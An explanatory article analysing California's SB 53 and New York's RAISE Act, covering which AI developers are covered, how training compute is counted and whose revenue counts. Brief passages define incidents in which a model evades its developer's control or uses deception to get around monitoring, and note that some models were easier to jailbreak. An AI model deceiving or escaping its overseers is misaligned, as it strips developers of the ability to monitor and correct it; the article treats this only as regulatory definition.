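# Self-determined coverage and published safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

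## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) apply to companies that train the largest AI models. Both laws require these companies to publish how they handle the risk of very serious harm and to report certain incidents to the state, and both prohibit them from misleading the public about either. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet or requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

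Coverage under both laws is self-determined. Each developer works out for itself whether its models are big enough and its revenue high enough for the law to apply, and is left to act on the answer. No agency has the task of measuring training runs or ruling on coverage. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, therefore advises developers to begin by writing a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, group revenue and connections to New York. New York comes closest to having an official list of covered developers, because the biggest must register there and the state must publish their names. But the list may omit developers that should have registered and didn't.

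### The definitions

The two states use almost the same definitions, so this section describes them together. The definitions come from the text of the Californian act, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and from the bill that became the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers the systems behind general-purpose chatbots but not a system that only recommends films. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training the developer uses to modify the model.

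The laws then define two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that starts a training run intending to take it past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from that day, before outsiders have a finished model to examine. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (roughly, the companies under the same control), had more than $500 million in annual gross revenues in the preceding calendar year.

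A hypothetical start-up with $80 million in revenue that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not in the upper tier. If its 2026 revenue is $600 million, it enters the upper tier at the start of 2027, even if it has trained no new models. A hypothetical software company with $3 billion in revenue whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside both laws, because revenue counts only once a developer has passed the computing test.

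The duties concern catastrophic risk. Both laws use this term for a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, will leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools, deepfakes and bad medical advice fall outside the definition unless they lead to harm of that size in one of those ways. The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's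 share price does not count as property damage.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed. Unauthorized copying of a model's weights that hurts no one is therefore not, by itself, an incident that the developer must report.

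### The duties of each tier

In California, filings go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). In New York, they go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services. The two main public documents are the transparency report, which describes a particular model at its release, and the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk in general. Only California has a category of "covered employee", which means an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

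| Tier | Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | On the developer's website | On the developer's website |
| All frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents | To OES, within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
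| All frontier developers | Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
| All frontier developers | Refrain from silencing or punishing covered employees who report dangers or violations | Yes | No such rule |
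| Large frontier developers only | Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | On the developer's website | On the developer's website |
| Large frontier developers only | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Large frontier developers only | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Yes | Yes |
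| Large frontier developers only | Send in summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | To OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | To DIGIT, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT agrees to |
| Large frontier developers only | Give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No such rule |
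| Large frontier developers only | Register with the state | No | With DIGIT, by 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement | Who sues for civil penalties | Attorney General, against large frontier developers only | Attorney General, against large frontier developers only; DIGIT can itself fine a developer over registration |

The 24-hour warning is in addition to the report to the state. For New York, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) attributes this to DIGIT's page. Both states exempt the incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so the public sees only the framework and the transparency reports.

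A small frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law in both states, but neither attorney general can seek a penalty from it under these acts, because both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. California provides one other route to enforcement, since a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. The revenue test therefore adds duties for large developers and also determines whether the state can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the duties that apply to every frontier developer. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

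### Territory and exceptions

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. This limit is broad and excludes only models with no presence in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. On a natural reading, a developer in San Francisco or Paris does that in New York when it lets New Yorkers use its chatbot. SB 53 has no such clause, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that it may therefore reach developers outside California. The law firms' commentary cites no court ruling on the point.

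New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of universities, companies and the state government. The December 2025 version of the act exempted a university only if it did not later assign the research to another party, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text drops that condition but keeps the words "in New York state", so a Californian university that ran a frontier model in New York could not rely on the exception, at least on its wording. New York's definition of a "person" also covers only nongovernmental bodies.

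California's SB 53 has no exception for universities. Its exceptions are for cases where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and where federal law preempts it.

### How California arrived at its text

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at regulating frontier AI. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarises his first, the much more demanding SB 1047 of 2024. That bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and would have forbidden the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have involved several outside parties with some knowledge of who was training which models: a state Board of Frontier Models that could change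 by regulation which models the law covered, third-party auditors, and the operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he asked for rules based on evidence. SB 53 does little to address the first objection, because it keeps the size test. The California Legislature addressed smaller models in a single finding, where it acknowledged that they may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that another law may then be necessary.

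Newsom got more of what he wanted on the second complaint. He asked three scholars to lead a working group, whose final report appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) based their recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on "trust but verify". They argued that because developers know far more about their models than any government does, the state should make them publish what they know and ensure that somebody independent can check it. The tools they proposed for this included third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections.

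The working group also considered how a law should define which companies it covers. It suggested judging any threshold by how early developers can know they will cross it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify the result. Citing experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, it warned that a rule may fail through "widespread null compliance" where companies alone determine whether they are in scope. Training compute did fairly well on the first two criteria, and the group believed that those who run or monitor computing facilities might be able to verify it, which is roughly the check that SB 1047's rule for cluster operators would have supplied. The group still advised against using compute alone, and it was unenthusiastic about generic measures of company size because small firms can build influential models.

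SB 53 required more verification at the start of the summer than at the end. The same Assembly committee analysed an earlier version in July, in a paper also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That version had one tier, "large developers", identified by the 10^26 test, and the committee's amendments added a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. From 2027, the Attorney General was to define "large developer" by regulation. From 2030, each large developer would have needed a yearly third-party audit of whether it was following its own safety protocol.

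Legislators then amended the bill "to address opposition concerns", as the committee put it in September. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless amended. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supported it. The amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and ended the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. They also introduced two tiers of duties, which the committee explained by saying that the stricter duties should fall on the better-resourced companies while every frontier developer kept a baseline of transparency and reporting.

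These changes are usually described as a narrowing, which is mostly right, but they also extended some duties to smaller companies. Under the July amendments, a company with revenue of $50 million that had trained a frontier model would have had no duties. Under the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, it must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. A company with revenue of $300 million would have had the full set of duties under the amendments, but has only those two under the signed law.

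SB 53 has an annual review in place of the Attorney General's power. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider the working group's three points, including whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. So the legislators knew about this weakness and required the department to study it. Changing the definitions requires a new law.

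### How New York came to copy it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and chose different tests, based on what a developer had spent. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. A model also qualified if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to distill it from such a frontier model, which means using the larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for training.

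Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 despite reservations. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed because the legislature had agreed to a chapter amendment, a follow-up law whose content the governor and the legislature settle at the time of signing. In her press release announcing the deal, available as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she described the result as a "unified benchmark" with California.

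Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the whole December article and replaced it with one that adopts California's definitions, its two tiers and most of its duties. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, whereas the original would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Commentary on the RAISE Act from before the spring of 2026 may describe the repealed text, and some of it mixes the two.

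The training-cost tests went, and with them the separate rule for distilled models. A small model that learned from a giant one no longer counts as a frontier model on that ground. In exchange the upper tier now depends on revenue, which outsiders can look up for a listed company, whereas they can seldom find out what it paid for a training run. (For a privately held developer the gain is smaller.)

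New York kept some provisions that California lacks, including the 72-hour deadline, registration and a regulator with rule-making power. That regulator, DIGIT, may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The statute itself sets the thresholds, and the rule-making clause contains nothing about changing them. It is an open question whether DIGIT could use that clause to set up a procedure for ruling on doubtful cases, so that a developer near a threshold could ask before acting.

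## How does a developer tell whether a model passes 10^26 operations?

Both statutes set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither specifies how to count them. A developer whose largest model used a hundredth of the threshold, or ten times the threshold, doesn't need a precise method, but a developer near the line has to decide which operations to count, and that decision can change whether the law applies to it.

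### The statutory wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to pass that threshold. The New York State Senate copied these phrases almost word for word.

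The phrase "has trained" has no time limit. Under that wording, a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and has since withdrawn it is still a frontier developer, even though it finished training before either law took effect.

"Initiated the training of" is harder to apply, because a model one week into training has not yet been "trained using" 10^26 operations. Because the definition also includes the words "intends to use", the developer's planned total counts until the run is over. Two companies can therefore be running identical jobs on identical chips, each 2 × 10^25 operations in, and only the one that plans to continue to 1.5 × 10^26 is a frontier developer. The evidence of the plan (chip reservations, training schedules, budget approvals) is in the company's own files.

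A developer's status can also change when its plans do. A company that planned to stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier developer on the day it decides to continue past 10^26. A company that planned to pass 10^26 but abandons training at 8 × 10^25 presumably stops being a frontier developer, since it has not used that much computing power and no longer intends to, though neither definition addresses this case. Neither definition requires a developer to write down its plan before training starts.

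A developer that is covered early has only some of the duties at first, since the transparency report is not due until it deploys the model. But in California, from the first day of the training run, the developer may not silence covered employees and must tell them their rights. A developer with enough revenue must also have a published framework by then.

The total also includes operations used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that starts below 10^26 operations can therefore pass that threshold through later updates. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations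 and two later rounds of reinforcement learning took 1.5 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model during the second round, even if it has already been on sale for a year.

The phrase "integer or floating-point" refers to the two ways chips represent numbers. An operation counts the same whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers may spend less on electricity, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations it must count.

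### Estimating the count

A developer can add up operations from its own computing logs, or it can calculate them from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The standard formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens (short words or parts of longer ones). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

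For Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total that Meta reported.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should count only the active parameters, meaning those that process any one token. DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too many.

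Now take a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A training run of 0.96 × 10^26 operations is 4% short of the threshold. If the developer then uses a further 10% of that compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model passes the threshold. A developer that stopped counting at the end of the original run would classify itself wrongly.

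With smaller amounts of reinforcement learning, the answer depends on which operations are counted. The model first writes answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at the usual six. If the developer does this with 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own answers, the learning takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.96 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Writing the answers takes another 1.2 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26, just over it. The statutes refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, and the natural reading includes both steps, because the model would have nothing to learn from without the answers.

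Chips also tend to perform more operations than the formula gives. To save memory, engineers often program the chips to discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add up to two operations per parameter per token. If the hypothetical developer did this throughout, its original run alone would take 1.28 × 10^26 operations. The formula also omits some of the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, and the number of these omitted operations grows with the length of the passage.

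Neither statute settles whether the repeated calculations count. The chips performed them to train the model, so "trained using" seems to cover them. A developer could reply that the industry's standard formula leaves them out and that legislators must have had the usual measure in mind. The first argument looks stronger on a literal reading. The formula is good enough for a developer whose total is far from 10^26. A developer whose result is within about a third of 10^26 should check its logs and record in its coverage memorandum which operations it included.

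### Discarded runs, synthetic data, distillation and merging

Developers do a lot of computing that the definitions do not mention. The statutory list of later training begins with "shall include", so it is not exhaustive. Other computing can count if the model "was trained using" it. California's act also calls for liberal construction to serve its purposes, which would help an attorney general argue for a broad count.

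Before a final run, a developer usually trains many small test models and sometimes abandons a large one halfway. The statutory wording suggests that the compute for these models doesn't count, because it refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and a discarded model contributes nothing to the final model's weights, however much the engineers learned from it. By the same reasoning, if a run crashed and resumed from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy would count, because it shaped the final weights.

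Synthetic data is training text that another model has written. If a quarter of the hypothetical model's 40 trillion tokens came from a model of the same size, generating them took 8 × 10^24 operations, and adding those to the original run gives 1.04 × 10^26. The better reading again leaves them out, because running one model to produce text is not training another. The case is less clear than for discarded runs, since the text did go into the new model. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computing counts towards the European threshold. Neither state's law has such wording, which makes it harder to argue that legislators in California and New York meant the same thing.

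When a large "teacher" model is distilled into a smaller "student", the text of both laws is better read as counting only the student's training. SB 53 never had a rule for distilled models, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. New York removed its rule, and a court would probably treat that removal as deliberate.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that a developer could get around SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model with similar abilities. He suggested that California might have to count the teacher's computing toward the student's total. The loophole is smaller than he implied, because a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the teacher. If its revenue is high enough, it must also publish a framework and send the state summaries of any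 assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. It does avoid the transparency report on the student, which is the model the public uses. A company stays outside the law altogether only if it distills somebody else's teacher.

The text is least clear about merged models. A developer can combine two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. If each model took 6 × 10^25 operations, it is unclear whether the merged model's total is 6 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26. The wording slightly favors the larger figure, because the computing behind both models shaped the merged weights, but the definition refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular. If both models are variants of the same base, it makes sense to count the base only once.

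### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies download an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has published, and train it a little further for their own purposes. If this makes them frontier developers, the laws could cover businesses that people don't usually think of as AI developers, so this question matters more than the other doubtful cases.

Curl thought that the statute "seems to say yes" to counting the base model's training when another company fine-tunes it. His example was Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under that reading, if Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer. It might also be unable to find out, since Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing went into Qwen, and a regulator would not know either. Curl also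 saw a problem with not counting the base model's computing. Companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could then build products with near-frontier abilities on open-weight models and face little oversight.

Law firms have mostly left open whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. Davis Polk (2026) reads the threshold as including later training "applied to a preceding foundation model", but does not say that the same company must have trained both. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but its list omits fine-tuning. The National Law Review advises that fine-tuning needs "closer assessment".

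The definition of a frontier developer, which Curl did not discuss, suggests a narrower answer. The cumulative count is part of the definition of a frontier *model*. A frontier *developer* must have trained such a model and must also be someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it. Suppose a company downloads a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The result is a frontier model under the cumulative count. But the company itself has used a thousandth of the required computing power, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it is not a frontier developer.

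An attorney general could respond that the company "used" the original computing when it took over the resulting weights. That stretches the word, though California's liberal-construction clause gives the argument some support. The narrower reading also fits the legislators' stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. But under that reading, the fine-tuned model may be on sale with no transparency report covering it, because the company that fine-tuned it owes none and the original developer's report describes a different version.

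The same wording is hard to apply when affiliated companies share the training of a model. Both laws combine affiliates' revenue for the revenue test, but their definitions do not combine affiliates' operations for the computing test. If one company carries out an original run of 7 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but neither company has passed it alone. New York's law partly addresses this by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's chapter on frontier developers does not define "person", so California's Attorney General would have to argue from the act's purpose that the companies' operations should be counted together.

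### Is there any official guidance?

Neither state appears to have issued official guidance on these doubtful cases. In May 2026 the California Department of Technology repeated the statutory definitions on the page for its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* review and invited comments on them until 1 June, but did not explain there how to count operations. Curl hoped the department would settle the fine-tuning question by counting all the computing used to produce a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google but not Airbnb. He assumed the department could update the definition itself, but it can only advise the legislature.

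This question was still open in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, and eleven others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies should be subject to such laws as one of the choices California makes as implementation begins. In New York, the Department of Financial Services guidance described by the National Law Review covers filing deadlines. DIGIT's first annual report, due in 2028, may recommend changes to the RAISE Act.

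A developer with a doubtful case therefore has to choose a reading and be ready to defend it. A practical approach is to count twice, once including every operation that could count and once including only those the law clearly requires. The ambiguities matter only if the two totals fall on different sides of 10^26. In that case, the cautious course is for the developer to treat itself as covered, which for a company below the revenue threshold mostly means publishing a short report and being ready to report incidents.

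### Which models are over the line?

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls computing power "easy to count and hard to fake". Except in the doubtful cases, that is fair enough for a developer with its own logs. Outsiders can apply the formula only if they know the number of active parameters and training tokens, and the companies with the biggest models now rarely publish either figure. Otherwise, outsiders have to estimate from what is known about a developer's chips and how long it ran them.

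The public estimates are also old. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models over 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon and placed DeepSeek's latest models below it. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the statutory threshold, by June 2025. Rijo adds only that "far fewer" models are above 10^26. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the number above 10^26 is probably higher now, but neither source supports a figure for late 2026.

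Neither source gives a margin of error or the number of models that nobody can classify. An error matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a model estimated at 5 × 10^26 operations would still be over the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would still be well under it. With the same error, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 could fall anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26, so an outsider could not classify it. The range may be wider where a developer has disclosed nothing, as Curl reported of Alibaba and Qwen.

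Some developers may deliberately stay just below the threshold. That would be lawful, because a developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and keeps to the plan has classified itself correctly. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that more efficient training methods could produce more capable, and riskier, models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers may therefore give up less and less capability by staying below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins add that being under the threshold does not show that a model is safe: in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

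## Whose revenue counts towards the $500 million test?

A developer that has passed 10^26 operations must then determine its tier, which depends on whether it "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The quoted wording appears in both the California Legislature's act and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

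The test is easy to apply to the best-known companies. New York's registration portal is only for large frontier developers, and The Paypers, a trade publication, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must use it. A developer closer to $500 million has to interpret "gross revenues" and the "control" that makes another company an affiliate, since neither law defines these terms. The law firms' guides give little help. In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues advise companies to carry out their own "applicability analysis", and the National Law Review tells them to record affiliate revenue in the coverage memorandum, but neither explains how to calculate that revenue.

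### What makes another company an affiliate?

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The test therefore includes the revenue of parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. If a holding company owns 80% of an AI laboratory and 70% of a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count towards the $500 million threshold for the laboratory.

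The common controller can be a human being, since New York's definition of "person" includes an individual. Two companies with the same majority owner are therefore affiliates even if they have never done business with each other. Neither law limits the count to the owner's share, so all of the supermarket chain's revenue counts, not just 70% of it.

In both states, "control" probably means "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a person, whether that power comes from voting shares, a contract or something else. Rule 405, a federal securities rule, defines it that way, and the general definition in California's Corporations Code is much the same. Both states' definition of an affiliate closely follows the one in Rule 405 and resembles the one in the Corporations Code, and courts usually assume that legislators who borrow a legal phrase meant its established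 sense.

On that reading, a majority of the votes is nearly always enough for control, but a company can have control without it. The Corporations Code requires more than 50% of the voting power only for a few purposes, including some mergers, which implies that its ordinary test is wider.

Some laws also presume control at a certain percentage of voting shares. The federal Investment Company Act presumes it above 25%, and New York's Insurance Law presumes it at 10%. The 10% figure could matter because the Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, supervises insurers under that law. But the department's cybersecurity regulation defines control as the power to direct management and policies, without a percentage. The RAISE Act and SB 53 don't set a percentage either, and a court would be unlikely to add one.

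DIGIT might define "control" using its rule-making power, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes has no broad counterpart in California. Defining an undefined word would be a more ordinary use of that power than changing a threshold. If New York adopted the insurance presumption, a laboratory in which a big corporation held 15% of the votes might count as large in New York but not in California, even though the statutory wording is identical.

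### Do major investors count?

The law firm Steptoe describes a developer's affiliates under SB 53 as "potentially including major investors", but gives no reasoning. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most independent laboratories have taken money from very large companies. If a big investment made the investor an affiliate, nearly all of those laboratories would be large frontier developers from the start, regardless of their own revenue.

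There are some arguments for that result. SB 53 requires an annual review that is supposed to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and a start-up with several billion dollars from Silicon Valley's richest companies is well resourced by any ordinary standard. California's liberal-construction clause also gives that result some support.

The text supports the opposite reading, though. It makes control the test, and an investor can put in a great deal of money without getting any power to direct the company. New York's legislators did set ownership thresholds for disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer that registers must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, while the threshold for a publicly traded one is 50%. If legislators had meant 5% ownership to make someone an affiliate,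 they would probably have said so in the definition of an affiliate.

So a minority investor is probably an affiliate only if it has some further source of power. The clearest cases are shares with extra votes, a right to appoint or remove most of the directors, or a contract that puts the investor in charge of running the business. One seat on a board of nine would not ordinarily be enough, nor would a right to see the accounts or to veto a sale of the company. Such a veto protects the investment but doesn't give the investor control over the laboratory's day-to-day decisions.

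It is harder to say whether a minority shareholder who also runs the company controls it. In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery found that Elon Musk, who held about 22% of Tesla's shares, controlled the company with respect to his own pay, partly because he was chief executive and had close ties to directors. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the pay award because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. The case concerned a director's duties to shareholders, so it doesn't bind anyone applying SB 53, but it shows that a court may find control at well below 50% ownership when the facts support it.

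Dependence on a supplier is another doubtful case. Suppose that a cloud company owns 20% of a laboratory, provides all its chips, and can withdraw them at 30 days' notice. An attorney general could argue that the resulting influence is power "by contract, or otherwise", in the words of the federal rule. But most businesses have a supplier they can't do without, and courts don't normally treat that supplier as their controller. The argument would be much stronger if the contract also let the cloud company choose which models the laboratory trained.

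### Four companies

Google DeepMind is the simplest case. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025, some 800 times the threshold. The result is the same whether the "person" that trained the Gemini models is DeepMind's British company, Google or both, because they and Alphabet are all affiliates of one another. If Gemini passes the computing test, its developer is clearly a large frontier developer.

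xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also clearly meets the revenue test. SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, and SpaceX takes in billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and its Starlink internet service. Revenue doesn't have to come from AI to count. Even before the deal, xAI had merged with the social network X, and outside estimates put X's advertising and subscription sales well above $500 million. Because Musk led both xAI and SpaceX, an attorney general could also have argued that the two companies were under common control before the acquisition.

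OpenAI and Microsoft are a better test of the minority-investor question, although the answer makes no practical difference. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new for-profit company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, but it had the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors. On the usual reading of control, the foundation is an affiliate and Microsoft probably isn't. Microsoft's accounts fit this reading, because it uses the equity method for its stake, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company without controlling it. This method keeps OpenAI's sales out of Microsoft's own revenue.

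Microsoft is therefore probably covered, and OpenAI certainly is, since its own sales are far above $500 million. The ownership question would matter only if OpenAI were much smaller.

Safe Superintelligence is such a laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion but had no product to sell. Reuters reported then that its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia. Money a company raises by selling its own shares is not revenue. If those facts still hold, Safe Superintelligence would fall below the $500 million threshold unless one of its owners controls it, and nothing public suggests that Alphabet or Nvidia does. If Steptoe's broader suggestion is right, Safe Superintelligence would exceed the threshold, because Alphabet's revenue alone is hundreds of times that amount.

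The answer is less certain for Safe Superintelligence than for the other three, because it depends on shareholder agreements that aren't public. It is also unclear whether the company has met the computing test.

### What counts as gross revenue?

The accounting questions matter to a company with sales of $480 million, but not to one with sales of $5 billion. The smaller company may well find them harder than the computing test, because "gross revenues" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

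The definitions have no geographical limit, so the natural reading is that worldwide revenue counts. If a French laboratory had worldwide sales of $700 million, with only $40 million of them in California, all $700 million would count on that reading. Legislators and regulators have added a limit to comparable laws where they wanted one. For example, New York's cybersecurity regulation has an exemption for small businesses that counts an affiliate's operations only if they are "in this State". A developer could argue for a narrower reading because California's supply-chain transparency law expressly refers to "worldwide" receipts and these definitions don't. That argument is weak, because the $500 million figure is meant to separate big companies from small ones, and a company's size doesn't depend on where its customers live.

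Many laboratories sell access to their models through the big cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep a share. Under American accounting rules, how much revenue the laboratory records from these sales depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. If the laboratory does, it is the "principal" and records the full price. If the cloud company does, the laboratory records only what the cloud company pays it.

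Consider a developer with $300 million in direct sales whose cloud customers pay another $240 million, of which the cloud company keeps a fifth:

- Recording the full price gives $300 million + $240 million = $540 million.
- Recording its own share gives $300 million + $192 million = $492 million.

The developer is large under the first method but not under the second. The word "gross" doesn't settle which method applies, because accountants also use "gross revenue" for the total before costs, and under the second method the cloud company's fifth was never the laboratory's revenue. It is sensible to follow the audited accounts, since a developer that reported $540 million to its investors would have trouble justifying a figure of $492 million to an attorney general.

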